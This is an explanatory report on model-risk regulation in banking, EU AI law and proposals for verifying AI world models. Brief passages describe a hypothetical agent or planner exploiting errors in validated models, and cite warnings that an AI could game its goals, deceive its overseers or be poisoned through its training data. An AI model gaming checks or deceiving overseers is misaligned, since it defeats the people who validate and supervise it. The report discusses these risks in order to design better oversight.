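After the losses, the OCC examined how JPMorgan developed and approved its VaR models. The bank was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had disapproved. The CIO had used its earlier VaR model for several years without the required approval, because the developers had not given the reviewers the documents they requested. The reviewers did not report this to senior management. They also approved other models despite finding significant faults in them. The examiners attributed these approvals to the review group's lack of stature in the bank.

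The OCC concluded that the group could not provide effective challenge "as required by regulatory guidance". The group mainly lacked influence, although the OCC also found that many of the model developers lacked the necessary technical skill. The OCC made the bank recalculate its risk-weighted assets, and the total went up.

SR 11-7 did not prevent the losses, because the bank did not follow the guidance it already had. But the guidance gave examiners a standard to hold the bank to, and they found problems in many models unrelated to the Whale. Levin still criticised the regulators for not objecting when JPMorgan changed its VaR model. The bank introduced a third version in September 2012, which cut VaR by about 20%. Levin found it hard to understand how the same kind of derivatives could become 50% less risky overnight, then more risky, then 20% less risky again.

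### Backtesting with 250 days

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of supervisors, agrees on capital rules that member countries write into their own law. In 1996 it introduced a simple backtest for VaR. A bank sets its VaR at the 99% level and counts the exceptions, which are the days out of the last 250 or so on which it lost more than its VaR. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

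If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. Among 100 banks with perfect models, about 11 would look suspicious each year.

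The Basel Committee therefore put models with up to four exceptions in a green zone, those with five to nine in a yellow zone, and those with ten or more in a red zone. A correct model lands in the red zone about once in 4,000 years, so supervisors could presume that a model there was faulty. In the yellow zone, they had to find out whether the exceptions came from a faulty model or from chance.

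The test is also easy to pass with a slightly wrong model. The table assumes that daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution:

| How far the model understates VaR | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 89% |
| 12% too low | 5 | 44% |
| 19% too low | 7.5 | 13% |
| 50% too low | 31 | Almost none |

The penalties were also too mild to give a bank more than a little reason to report its VaR honestly. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's basic capital for market risk was its average VaR times a multiplier, which was 3 in the green zone, rose from 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone and reached 4 in the red zone. Suppose a bank honestly reports a VaR of $100 million and needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million instead, it will soon be in the red zone, but it will need only 4 × $50 million, or $200 million. That is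 $100 million less capital, at least until its supervisor makes it repair the model.

Later Basel rules replaced VaR with another measure for setting this capital, but still use VaR for the backtest. The largest increase in the multiplier is still one-third, but a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year faces the harsher penalty of losing the right to use its own model.

Backtesting also doesn't account for the size of a loss. On two of its worst days in early 2012, the CIO's portfolio lost $415 million and $570 million. Each would count as one exception, the same as a loss $1 above the VaR. A backtest also takes months to reveal a fault, while the expansion of the CIO's portfolio took only three months. The Model Review Group's review in January and the Comprehensive Risk Measure's warning at the end of February both came early enough to have prevented at least the trades of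 late March.

### German banks and their default models

JPMorgan is a single case, and investigators went looking for misconduct there. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, looked for the same incentive in data on individual loans across Germany. From 2007, German banks could set capital for loans using their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Banks that chose this moved their portfolios over in stages, so the economists could compare loans already moved with loans still under the regulator's fixed weights.

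The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under the old one, but they had significantly lower risk weights.

The effect on capital can be large. Under the Basel formula for company loans, with the usual assumptions (the bank loses 45% of a loan in a default, and the loan has 2.5 years to run), the minimum capital for €100 million of loans is:

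| Default rate in the bank's model | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 2.0% a year | €9.2 million |
| 1.5% a year | €8.4 million |
| 1.0% a year | €7.4 million |

If the true default rate is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the bank needs €1.8 million less capital, a reduction of a fifth, for every €100 million it lends.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the loan officers knew about the risk and priced it in, although the model used for regulation did not show it. This suggests the banks were not simply making an honest mistake, which could otherwise explain the models' ratings because the financial crisis came soon after the change and most forecasters underestimated defaults in those years.

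In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, they add that banks with more to gain underreported their risk by more. The crisis alone doesn't easily explain this, because an unexpected wave of defaults should not make underreporting look worse at the banks that would save the most capital from it. The data can't show who in a bank was responsible, or whether the underreporting was deliberate. The same pattern could arise if modellers tried several reasonable methods and managers always preferred the one that needed less capital.

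Large banks gained most from the reform. They could afford to build the models, and they used the capital they saved to lend more, which hurt smaller banks that kept the fixed weights.

### A floor under the model's result

Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from its own model. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formulas would give. The bank uses the larger of

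its own models' total and 0.725 × the standard total.

Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion. A bank whose models give €80 billion uses €80 billion. If its models give €60 billion, it must use €72.5 billion, because the full floor is 72.5% of the standard figure. Making the models more optimistic would not lower that figure. The European Union is introducing the floor gradually, from 55% in 2026 to 72.5%, which it is due to reach in 2030.

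The floor doesn't depend on a reviewer's courage or an examiner's skill, because it works even if nobody finds the error. But it applies only to the bank's total, so one portfolio's figure can still be far too low. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each measured at €100 billion under the standard formulas, so that its floor is €145 billion. If a model built honestly gives €95 billion for the first, the bank can still push the second down to €50 billion before the floor stops it. The floor also puts a bank that really is very safe at a disadvantage, because once its models' total falls below the floor, it saves no more capital by choosing safer loans.

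In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to total assets whatever their risk. A bank can't lower that requirement with a model that makes its assets look safer. But it needs as much capital for a safe government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling company, so it may prefer the loan, which earns more interest. A leverage ratio therefore works best alongside rules that depend on risk.

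Levin recommended that regulators push banks towards standard models. This would give banks much less room for manipulation and leave regulators with fewer models to check. But if every bank used the same model, they would all share its errors, and might all buy an asset whose risk it underestimates. Supervisors can instead let banks keep separate models and require extra capital when those models are deficient. Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity* studies this requirement for models of borrower default.

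### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas. It still has the three parts of validation, and it still describes effective challenge as the work of people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Many of the details are looser:

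| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic in spreadsheets |
| Validators | Generally staff who don't build or use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Judged by the rigour of the review, not the bank's organisational structure |
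| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |
| Vendor models | Validated like the bank's own | Still validated, by the bank or an outsider, though the vendor may withhold code and data |
| If a bank doesn't comply | Examiners could cite the guidance | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

A smaller bank may still need to follow the guidance if its models are unusually complex or widely used. Banks can also use a model before validating it when the need is urgent, as long as they tell the people affected about its limitations and put controls on its use, such as limits on how far the bank uses it. JPMorgan's traders would almost certainly have described their need as urgent in January 2012, but the CIO was using its new model to get around a limit.

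Despite their promise not to criticise banks, the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". In 2012 the OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", so an examiner who found the same failings today could still act on them.

### Would looser guidance have caught the Whale?

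The agencies say they drew on fifteen years of supervision, feedback from the industry and changes in modelling. Their case is good for small banks. A bank with a few branches may have one purchased model for scoring car loans, and can learn little by paying a consultant to validate it every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the office had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually. Another argument, a legal one, is that agencies can publish guidance without the public consultation that a binding rule usually needs, so examiners should not enforce guidance as though it were a rule. All three agencies adopted that principle in 2021.

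A defender of the change can add that detailed guidance did little to help JPMorgan's reviewers. A bank can have a model inventory, a review group and a yearly timetable and still let traders overrule the reviewers. Judging reviews by their rigour could discourage banks from treating them as paperwork.

But examiners often find smaller faults before a disaster. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's reviewers have waited a year for the documents on a model, and the bank has lost no money on the model so far. Under the old guidance, the examiner could cite the bank for failing to validate the model. Now the examiner has to show that the delay is unsafe or unsound, and the bank will reply that nothing has gone wrong. At JPMorgan, an early finding of this kind could have drawn senior managers' attention to the CIO's missing approval years before the new VaR model was introduced.

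The new wording on independence is also weaker than it looks, because a review can be rigorous on paper and still omit the one question that would cost the reviewer's manager money. Federal Reserve guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them, so an examiner can raise the point, but the bank can answer that it may choose its own structure. The German evidence suggests that such incentives affect models at many banks, mostly large ones, which the guidance is now meant for. The $30 billion threshold therefore seems sensible, but the agencies could have raised it without also giving up criticism of the large banks.

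The exclusion of simple spreadsheet arithmetic is less serious. The formula that misled JPMorgan was simple arithmetic, but it was part of a VaR model, so it should still count. A bank that lists its models by file could still leave such a spreadsheet out of the inventory because each of its formulas looks trivial.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, or agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their own risk management and governance for these systems. A neural network that estimates whether a borrower will repay is still covered, because it is neither generative nor agentic.

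The old guidance did not fit such systems perfectly either, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. A chatbot that drafts letters to customers hardly meets that definition. But an agent that manages money will usually rely on models that do meet it, and the new guidance treats the agent and those models separately.

Suppose a bank gives an agent the job Hagan proposed, dividing positions between two books to minimize the capital required. The guidance covers the models that set the capital but not the agent. A validator will test the models on portfolios the bank has held, but the agent may try a million divisions and choose one unlike any of those portfolios because the models underestimate its risk. Each model could pass validation while the combination of models and agent fails. A careful validator would test the models on the agent's choices, but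 the guidance does not call for this.

The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks for comments and imposes no requirements, so banks will have no American guidance on managing these systems as models until the agencies have read the comments and written that guidance.

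### Britain and Canada

Other supervisors have kept AI within their guidance on models. In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its guidance, SS1/23, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks and other large lenders and investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These are the firms with the incentive seen in Germany. The guidance's definition of a model allows for outputs that aren't numbers, so a language model that writes credit assessments can count as one.

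SS1/23 has a separate principle on independent validation, and it expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for how it manages model risk. At JPMorgan, the reviewers didn't tell senior management that a model lacked approval. With such a manager in place, a British supervisor would at least have known whom to ask. A named manager can still favour the traders, but could find it harder to deny responsibility afterwards.

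Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, with expectations that depend on an institution's size and the riskiness of its models. Its definition of a model explicitly includes artificial intelligence and machine learning. E-23 covers each model from the reason for building it to its retirement, so a bank has to decide how to handle a model that keeps learning after approval.

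| | United States, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms allowed to use their own models for capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Included if it meets the definition of a model | Included if it meets the definition of a model |
| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |

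All three are guidance and lack the legal force of North America's mandatory grid standards. The British and Canadian supervisors can still demand improvements from a bank that falls short of their expectations. A bank that uses one lending agent in New York, London and Toronto may have to validate it for London now and for Toronto from May 2027. The bank could show the same validation to its examiners in New York, but they can't criticise it merely for ignoring SR 26-2.

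## Current AI law and proposals for auditing world models

Banks, electricity grids and driverless cars each have their own rules for checking models. The European Union's AI Act applies across most industries, but it sorts AI systems by purpose, and the only purpose of many world models is to train or test another system. Researchers have proposed ways to check the world model itself.

### Safety components in the AI Act

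The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that some systems qualify because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others qualify because they have a listed use, such as serving as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

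In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the amended definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and software intended solely for "performance optimisation" does not have one.

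Dispatch software that looks for the cheapest way to supply a city has no safety function if cutting costs is its only stated purpose. It could still qualify as a safety component because of the harm its failure could cause, but the European Commission reads that part of the definition narrowly. The draft examples in its *Critical Infrastructure* exclude an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

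Under the draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. This division works poorly for planning systems, because they act on other systems' predictions. The examples also aren't entirely consistent, since a system that predicts sewage overflows into drinking water is high-risk even though it only makes forecasts. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

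### A simulator used only for training or testing

Suppose a company trains a traffic-light controller in a simulator, tests it there and installs only the controller. The controller is high-risk, but the simulator probably isn't, because it is not a component of the controller and nobody uses it to run traffic. The Act also exempts most testing and development work done before a system goes on the market. The simulator's classification is an inference, because none of the Commission's draft infrastructure examples is a simulator of this kind. A lawyer could argue that a bad simulator endangers people by producing a bad controller, but would first have to show that the simulator is a "component".

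The Act can apply to the simulator indirectly, because the controller's provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data and must document its tests. Simulated traffic presumably counts as data, so an authority could ask how well it matches real traffic. But providers of most high-risk infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, and the authority may not ask until after an accident. For driverless cars, the Act leaves most technical requirements to vehicle law, which requires a simulation handbook, but this requirement does not apply to the company with the traffic lights.

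If a planner uses the model while running the traffic lights, the model is part of the system that controls them, and the case for treating it as a safety component is much stronger.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

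### Proving that a system is safe within a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a much stricter standard. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious fault. Developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs would do to its surroundings, and how uncertain those predictions are.
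- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Verification here means proving something about the AI system within the world model. Comparing the model with reality is a separate task, usually called validation.

The verifier produces a certificate that other people can check. Even when a proof is extremely hard to find, a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust the company or the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a planner. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned.

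One of their examples is a driverless car. The version below uses the braking formula from the wet-road example, with invented numbers:

1. In the world model, stationary obstacles come into view at least 40 m ahead, the car brakes at once, and the friction between tyres and road is between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The specification is that the car never hits an obstacle.
3. The verifier calculates that, even at a friction of 0.4, the car can stop within 39 m from 63 km/h. It then proves that the driving software never exceeds 63 km/h on this road.

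This proof covers every friction value in the range and every permitted position of the obstacle, which no number of test drives could do. But if the road freezes and friction falls to 0.1, the car needs 156 m to stop, and it hits an obstacle 40 m away at about 54 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a road without ice.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to check the model's assumptions while the car drives, and a backup system to take over if those assumptions fail. The backup has a simpler specification and relies on fewer assumptions about the road. On the icy road, it could slow the car to 30 km/h, from which the car can stop within 40 m. But slowing from 63 to 30 km/h takes about 120 m on ice, and an obstacle might appear in that distance. So the monitor would have to detect the ice before the car reached it, perhaps from a temperature sensor or a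 report from another car.

### How a small model error weakens the guarantee

A simple formula shows how the guarantee depends on the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 94% for one minute, 55% for ten minutes and less than 3% for an hour. The real probability may be much higher, because many errors in the model do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

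One way to limit the loss is to approve a system for only a short period and require a new proof before it continues. This helps if the new proof uses fresh observations, such as the current road temperature. Repeating the old calculation every minute would leave the risk over an hour unchanged.

Somebody also has to estimate ε, and a test on ordinary driving logs could give a value that is far too low, because a planner may steer towards situations in which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it need not keep searching for a higher score. The plasma controller at TCV had a target of this kind. But a car company will still want short journeys, and a planner seeking the fastest route the specification allows can rely on an error in the model.

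### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column below gives an idea of what a reviewer could examine at each level:

| Level | World model | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and software | The AI system's behaviour |
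| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect | Whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Each assumption |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The proof and the starting conditions |
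| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The proof |

The learned Doom game would be at Level 1, and the Waymo World Model probably would be too. At Level 5, a company might prove that its dispatch software never requests more than 600 MW from a line, whatever happens outside the computer. The proof would not show whether 600 MW is safe, because that depends on the real grid.

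The paper also puts models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, at least where they know or control the environment. This seems generous, because engineers wrote the western American grid model by hand and it wrongly showed the grid surviving the events of August 1996. They could inspect its assumptions, which made it easier to repair afterwards, but a proof based on it beforehand would not have held for the real grid that day.

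### People, biology and open environments

A road with stationary obstacles is fairly easy to model, but a common objection to guaranteed safety is that nobody can build an adequate model of people, living bodies or a busy street, or check one if they did. Earlier cases give this objection some support. Much of the uncertainty in CovidSim came from not knowing how people would respond to distancing, and the drug researchers' predictors gave conflicting results about which molecules would work.

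Some of the paper's own examples need models of this kind, including an AI that designs interventions to "verifiably stabilise" the climate and a medical system with a model of the human body. Recent climate models, however, differ threefold in how much warming they project when carbon dioxide doubles. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

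They reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, because critics can then see what it omits, such as the ice in the car example. But being explicit doesn't make a model trustworthy, and a certificate might lead people to trust it too much.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model may be inside a network that nobody can read, and a proof of safety has to cover every way things could go wrong, whereas a harmful plan has to work in only one way.

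Their most practical answer is to use conservative models. The model can allow a pedestrian to make any movement up to a certain speed, instead of predicting one, and the verifier must show that the car is safe in every case. This reduces performance. Suppose a woman stands 2 m from the car's path, and the model allows her to run towards it at 3 m/s. She could reach it in two-thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can slow by only about 17 km/h in that time, so to be sure of stopping first, it would have to pass her at about 17 km/h or less. A car that treated everyone on the pavement this way would be very safe, but so slow that it would be almost useless in a city.

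Engineers can give up some of that safety by assuming that people rarely run into the road, but they then need evidence of how rarely. They can also combine levels, using strict models of the brakes and looser ones of pedestrians, but the result is only as certain as its loosest assumption.

Other replies avoid the hardest cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could reject a fixed list of sequences without any model of the human body, although somebody would still have to decide what belongs on the list. Monitoring helps when a departure from the model shows up quickly and the system can switch to a safe state, but it helps much less with a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

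### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is putting £59 million into a programme based on this approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, first author of the paper that proposed the approach, initially ran the programme, and Nora Ammann, a co-author, has since taken over. The programme's account of its progress therefore comes from people who helped propose the idea.

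In early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields, such as balancing an electricity grid, with mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs before they take effect.

ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a team that would develop the machine learning the programme needed, but in late 2025 it cancelled the competition for this funding and moved the money into tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

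The programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects, including one to protect code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each defending team and £2–3 million for a team that tries to break into their systems.

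The programme's tools were still under development in the autumn. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that together are meant to define languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. The physical application ARIA describes in most detail concerns medicine deliveries. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of how those chains operate. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools based on those models.

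Cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin because the world model is much simpler. For a program, it consists mainly of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Even this model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the model left out.

The change of direction means the programme will produce less evidence on whether people can model a physical system accurately enough for a proof about it to be worthwhile. Ammann still hopes to cover energy, transport and scientific modelling later, and may open another round of funding in 2027, the programme's last year. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, she suggests verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could show that two parts of an epidemic model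 use the same infectious period, but not that the period is correct.

### Stanford's proposals for independent testing

In the July 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang and colleagues propose better tests instead of proofs. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop shared ways of measuring how well a world model matches reality. Agencies that know a particular industry would define the operating conditions and decide which incidents companies must report. Until these methods are ready, regulators would continue to require rigorous field tests.

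In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Fei-Fei Li points out that leading models now get near-perfect scores on simulated tasks although they are much less reliable in the real world. Those benchmarks no longer help buyers choose between them, so better tests are needed. Besides a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, NIST would need a procedure for testing a model on the plans a planner chooses. Zhang and colleagues call for tests of whole systems, which could include such a procedure, but they don't describe one.

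The proposal to have someone other than the developer choose the test conditions is hard to carry out, because the developer usually knows most about what makes its system fail. A transport agency, for example, may not know that spray from lorries interferes with a particular lidar. The agency could require the vendor to disclose every known failure, then have an independent tester choose some conditions from that list and add others that the vendor hasn't seen.

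Zhang and colleagues say that a public agency relying on a vendor's simulator must be able to examine it and must also test the system in the real world. Amy Zegart, a co-author of the brief, suggests in the interview that every government purchase should require this. An agency could put such a condition in its next contract without waiting for a new law. But this would not cover systems that governments don't buy, such as a private robotaxi service or a retailer's ordering software.

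Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether "examine" means reading the simulator's documentation, running scenarios on the vendor's computers or having a copy of the simulator. The agency would need a copy to search for errors without the vendor seeing what it tries.

### A few firms with most of the data

A company that operates thousands of vehicles or robots records what each machine did and what happened next. Those records improve its world model, which helps it deploy more machines and collect more records. Zhang and colleagues expect this advantage to last and warn that governments could come to depend on a few suppliers, some of them foreign, for simulators they cannot inspect or replace.

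This concentration makes both competition and checking harder. An independent validator needs data that the builder didn't use, but the builder may own nearly all the available data. If several hospitals, ports and warehouses buy robots trained in one company's simulator, the robots may share the simulator's errors, and comparing the robots wouldn't reveal those errors.

The proposed remedy is a set of public simulators and a public collection of action records, such as the movements of robots and the people who operate them remotely. The National Science Foundation would coordinate both through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. Other agencies would provide test sites for their own industries.

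Public data would help universities and start-ups build models, but part of the collection must stay secret if it is also to be used for checking them. Otherwise builders will train on all of it, and a model may score well only because its training data included the answers. Shared data can also spread mistakes, as when CMIP's faulty ozone file affected several climate models at once. A collection from university laboratories may contain little about busy roads or rare accidents. Fleet owners have records of these, but the brief does not propose requiring them to contribute.

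HAI has ties to Nvidia, Google and World Labs, and a start-up such as World Labs could gain from the data collection. That is a reason to let a public body decide which data to pay for.

### Validation according to use

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* updates a set of principles for AI oversight in response to the HAI brief. Under these principles, whoever deploys a system must establish that its world model is valid for the intended use before relying on it. This duty applies when the system's conclusions are used to move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification.

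This would cover the traffic-light simulator (which the EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover) because the company uses it to decide that the controller is safe. It would probably also cover the grid imbalance forecast if operators rely on it to keep the grid stable. The deployer also has to record which version of the simulator it used, what the system perceived, what it concluded and what it did. After a crash, an investigator could use this record to find out whether a bad sensor reading or a bad prediction came first.

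The framework includes questions about who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if it proves inadequate. These questions would be useful in a contract, but the framework has no legal force and doesn't set a standard of accuracy. It also makes the deployer responsible, though the deployer may have bought the system from a company that won't share its simulator. A warehouse owner in that position could compare predicted and actual departure times, but couldn't find out why they differed.

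World models can also fail because someone attacks them. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) surveys possible attacks, such as planting false records in the training data or interfering with a sensor. A validator who tests the model on data that hasn't been tampered with may miss such an attack. Parmar also warns that an AI able to predict the results of its actions may be better at gaming its goals or deceiving its overseers, and that people may trust a precise-looking prediction too readily. He wants developers to treat world models as strictly as flight-control software or medical devices. Parmar works for a security firm, which has an interest in stricter security, but the law school's framework also calls for deployers to defend the model against tampering.

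### Who would pay and who would have access

Few of these proposals come with a budget, and several only imply who would bear the cost:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would have access | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Developers of risky systems | Regulators and the public could examine the assumptions and specifications | What level of world model each use needs, and who decides that a model is good enough |
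| Safeguarded AI | British taxpayers, until the end of 2027 | Anyone could use most of the tools; some applications may stay private | Who maintains the tools afterwards, and whether regulators will accept the proofs |
| HAI's tests and simulator access | The US government, partly through the prices it pays vendors | Public agencies and independent testers | The budget, the depth of access and how much field testing is enough |
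| HAI's public data | The US government | Universities, start-ups and public agencies | Whether companies with large fleets would contribute |
| Stanford Law School's principles | Probably the deployer | Not specified | How accurate a model must be, and who enforces the duty |
| Parmar's stricter treatment | Probably developers and deployers | Not specified | Which authority would set and enforce the standard |

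Small deployers would struggle most with the cost of validation. A warehouse company with a dozen forklifts can't afford a team of simulation experts, while the vendor can spread that cost over hundreds of customers. Those customers could jointly pay an independent validator to test the parts of the model they all use, such as the part that predicts how a forklift brakes. Each customer would still have to check what is specific to its own site, such as whether two forklifts can pass each other in a narrow aisle.
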